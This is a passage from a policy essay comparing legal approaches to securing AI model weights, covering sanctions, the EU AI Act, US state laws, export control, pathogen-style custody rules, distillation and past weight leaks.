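Since early 2026 the US government has also used sanctions against the people who profit from a theft abroad. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes the first sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, announced in February 2026. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that on October 19 the State Department used the same law against five Chinese entities: Ding's startup, Zhisuan, and companies connected with the investors who had funded it. The Chinese government objected.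 Sanctions don't require a defendant in custody, and they can hurt a company that wants American customers, investors or suppliers, but they would matter much less to a spy agency.

### Security duties in the EU and three states

The laws that punish thieves come into play after the weights have gone. A newer group of laws places duties on the developer beforehand.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A recital mentions model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data. The European Commission has been able to enforce this and the Act's other duties for such models since August 2026.

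The word "adequate" gives engineers little guidance. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance, is more specific. A signatory states which attackers its security should stop, which must include insiders as well as outside attackers who don't work for a state. It keeps a register of everywhere it stores unreleased weights, encrypts them, limits who and what can access them, and has outside parties test the defenses. METR (2025), in a template for company safety frameworks, points out that the code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice.

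A company that has signed the code should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the copying of weights out of its systems, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. The code doesn't require protection against the most capable states, so a company could comply at something like SL3. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that its security is adequate.

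California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for their largest models. The framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework. But each company decides what to promise in its framework, so a developer that promises little runs little risk of a penalty.

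Another weakness of SB 53 is that it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the abandoned export entry. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, so some of the weights most worth stealing may fall outside the law, depending on how the state counts training on material from other models.

The other weakness is in the reporting rule. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," which includes unauthorized access to weights or their removal only if it "results in death or bodily injury." If a foreign agency steals a model and uses it without injuring anyone, the developer doesn't have to tell California. A later attack with the stolen model might make the theft reportable, but by then hospitals and power companies would have lost months they could have used to prepare.

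New York's legislature first wrote a better rule. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, required developers to report a theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt yet. The state then agreed to amendments that brought the act much closer to California's. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The short deadline will help with a theft that has caused no visible harm only if regulators can treat the theft itself as the incident.

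Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and comes closest to a true security duty, since it requires large developers to protect their weights, not just describe how they do so. From 2028 they must also undergo annual independent audits, which no other state law yet requires. An auditor can check whether a company keeps its weights where it says it does. This check is important because customers can't judge a developer's security, and successful thieves have no reason to reveal its failures.

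### How the three framings handle theft

Product-security law can easily identify who has a duty to secure the product, but that party owes the duty to customers. The test under the Cyber Resilience Act is whether an attacker can use the product to harm the people who bought it. A thief who copies the weights leaves the product working as before. The act's reporting duties therefore cover theft only indirectly, for instance if the thief broke in through a flaw that also endangers customers.

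The product framing fits tampering better than theft. An intruder who can read the weights may also be able to change them and plant a backdoor, which would give every customer a compromised model. The manufacturer and its customers both want to prevent this, so a duty to protect the product's integrity serves both. Security teams would use many of the same measures against copying and tampering, so a strict product rule might reduce theft as a side effect.

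Export control has severe penalties and is good at blocking a sale to a dangerous buyer, but a developer whose weights are stolen has not applied to export anything. An American insider who copies a model to a drive and keeps it in the United States has exported nothing. Since November 2026, no entry on the US export control list has covered weights, so even a thief who carries them abroad may break export law only if the recipient or the use is restricted.

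Entry 4E091 included useful security requirements for facilities where allied companies kept weights they had received without a license. Export officials can thus use a license, or an exception to one, to demand good security from whoever receives the weights. But the requirements applied only to weights that crossed a border, so a developer that kept its model in Iowa did not have to meet them, although the rule was meant to prevent even one copy from being diverted.

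Publication norms don't bind thieves, so they offer no protection against a crime syndicate. They do have some influence on the people around a theft. A hosting platform can refuse a stolen file, and researchers can decline to build on it. Norms can also lead a developer to share its weights with fewer people.

### Custody duties, as for dangerous pathogens

Two incidents led the US to regulate possession of dangerous pathogens. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud over how he had placed the order. Congress responded by regulating transfers of listed pathogens. After someone killed five people in 2001 by mailing anthrax to journalists and senators, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possesses them.

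Under the resulting Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before holding a listed agent. It needs a written security plan and a named official responsible for it. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The laboratory keeps an inventory, gets approval before sending the agent to another registered laboratory, and accepts inspections. If it discovers that material is missing, it must tell the government immediately, even if no one has been hurt, and send a full report within seven days.

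A similar law for weights could work in these steps.

1. A developer tests a new model before release, and registers it if the results pass a threshold for serious danger.
2. The regulator sets a minimum security level for the model, which might be SL3 for most registered models and SL4 for a few.
3. The developer lists every complete copy and everyone who can read one, including staff at cloud companies and contractors.
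4. It gets approval before giving the file to anyone else.
5. It reports a suspected theft at once, in confidence, and the regulator warns those who need to prepare.
6. The duty ends when the developer securely deletes the weights or when equally capable ones are freely available.

This framing does well on the most important of the five criteria. The holder of the weights is easy to identify, and the duty applies before the break-in. Ordinary customers of a hosted model would hardly notice it. The remedy after a theft is poor, as it is under every framing, because a developer can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card. Early warning still has some value, because software companies could use the original model to look for the flaws that a thief would find with the copy.

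The duty also wouldn't bind the thief, and it binds foreign developers only as far as the state imposing it has power over them. If criminals stole a closed model from a laboratory in Beijing, Americans might be harmed too, but American inspectors couldn't have prevented the theft. The AI Act goes somewhat further, because its cybersecurity duty covers any provider with a systemic-risk model on the EU market.

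There are good objections to comparing model weights with anthrax. A laboratory can keep anthrax in one locked freezer and limit access to a few people, whereas a popular model has to be loaded on thousands of chips, often in rented buildings, and serve the public continuously. Custody rules written for freezers would make hosting impossible, so the regulator would have to allow supervised use while forbidding the removal of complete copies. The bandwidth cap is meant to do roughly this.

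Custody rules also protect poorly against trusted insiders. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army laboratory scientist with authorized access to anthrax, though he died before any trial. The government later added continuing checks on people who work with the most dangerous agents. Such checks are intrusive, and AI companies employ many more people than an anthrax laboratory. Giving fewer employees access to the weights would reduce both the risk of theft and the number of people who need checks.

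The most uncomfortable objection is that a developer could end its custody duties by publishing its weights. A company that kept a dangerous model on its own servers might face inspections that it could avoid by releasing the model to everyone. Lawmakers could close this gap only by also requiring approval to release registered weights, which the First Amendment would make legally harder in the United States.

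### Distillation is a different problem

The Next Web reported that three US security agencies, in an advisory issued on September 8, 2026, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation differs from stealing weights in ways that affect the remedy, though politicians often call it theft too.

A company that trains its own model on another model's answers gets a new model with some of the original's abilities, but not the original weights. It needs chips and engineers to do this, and the new model may lack rare skills that the company's questions didn't draw out. Someone who steals the weights gets all the original's abilities at once, including those the developer blocks in the hosted version.

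Securing the weight file does not prevent distillation, which is training another model on the first model's outputs. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own model R1. If each example were 10 kilobytes, the set would total 8 gigabytes. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day on outbound data, a terabyte of weights would take 100 days to copy out, but a set this size would take less than one. The traffic would also look normal, because it would consist of answers to paying customers.

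The law is less clear too, as Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026) notes. American trade-secret law expressly permits reverse engineering, or working out how something functions by studying an honestly obtained copy, and distillation resembles this. But the law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names has misrepresented itself. OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, but a breach of contract is a matter for a civil court, and a Chinese defendant might ignore the judgment.

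Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. They have a point, since American developers also distill their own large models into small ones. The objection is to distilling another company's model without permission and at that company's expense. Hosted-service providers are best placed to respond by closing suspicious accounts. A custody law should leave distillation out, because a duty to guard a file can't sensibly cover the answers the developer sells.

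### Weights that leak

The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023, after Meta gave its LLaMA models to approved researchers who had agreed not to use them commercially. Somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. The leak involved no break-in, and Meta has never publicly named the person responsible.

Meta sent copyright notices to get links and download tools removed from GitHub. It may not have had a copyright to enforce, because copyright protects human authorship and no human chooses the value of a weight. The notices came too late anyway. Within weeks programmers had got the smallest model running on a laptop, and a Stanford team had fine-tuned it into a chatbot for less than $600. The Stanford team used LLaMA for research, as Meta's terms allowed, but many hobbyists used the leaked files. In July Meta released the next version, Llama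 2, for anyone to download.

In January 2024 an employee of a company testing models from Mistral, a French developer, posted one of them on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show which recipient a file came from. He didn't demand its removal, but suggested that the poster consider crediting Mistral. Both companies had trusted people with the file, so these cases don't contradict the finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft. But they suggest that a custody law should cover recipients as strictly as developers.

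Neither leak did much known harm, because the models were weak by today's standards. A leak of a model like Mythos 5 could do more harm. US export rules exclude "published" technology and software, so such a leak would also raise the question of whether secret weights count as published if a thief uploads them to a public website.

A thief who posts stolen weights on a public website has probably published them under the rule's wording. The test is whether the public can get the material without restrictions on passing it further, and the rule gives posting on public websites as an example. It doesn't matter under this test who posted the material or whether they had the right to. A government lawyer could reply that stolen files do carry restrictions, since trade-secret law forbids people to pass on a secret they know was stolen. That argument is respectable, but the rule seems to refer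 to conditions set by whoever releases the material, and thieves don't usually set any.

The thief could still be guilty. The file was not yet public when he sent it to a foreign server, so he would have needed an export license if export law controlled it. Everyone who downloaded it afterward would be in a stronger legal position.

Trade-secret law leads to much the same result. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against one of the people who had posted the DVD-unlocking program from *Corley*, because so many others had posted it by then that it was probably no longer secret. A developer that acted within hours of its weights being posted might persuade a judge to act against the first few websites, but after a week it would be suing over weights that anyone could find.

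A leak could also have loosened the controls on other companies' models. Entry 4E091 exempted closed models that took fewer operations to train than a developer would need to match the best published model. If thieves had uploaded the world's strongest closed model, and the upload counted as publication, nearly every weaker model would have dropped out of the licensing system the same day. The EU's code of practice similarly exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is publicly available for download.

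This makes some sense, because guarding a weaker model achieves little once a stronger one is freely available. But it lets a thief end other people's duties, and a model that is weaker overall may still be better at something dangerous, such as designing proteins. Regulators could avoid both problems by counting only releases that the developer made or approved, and by reviewing the remaining models one at a time after a leak. China's draft may already do the first, perhaps by accident, because it exempts technology made public through an open-source release or an academic paper, which doesn't describe stolen weights that a thief uploads.
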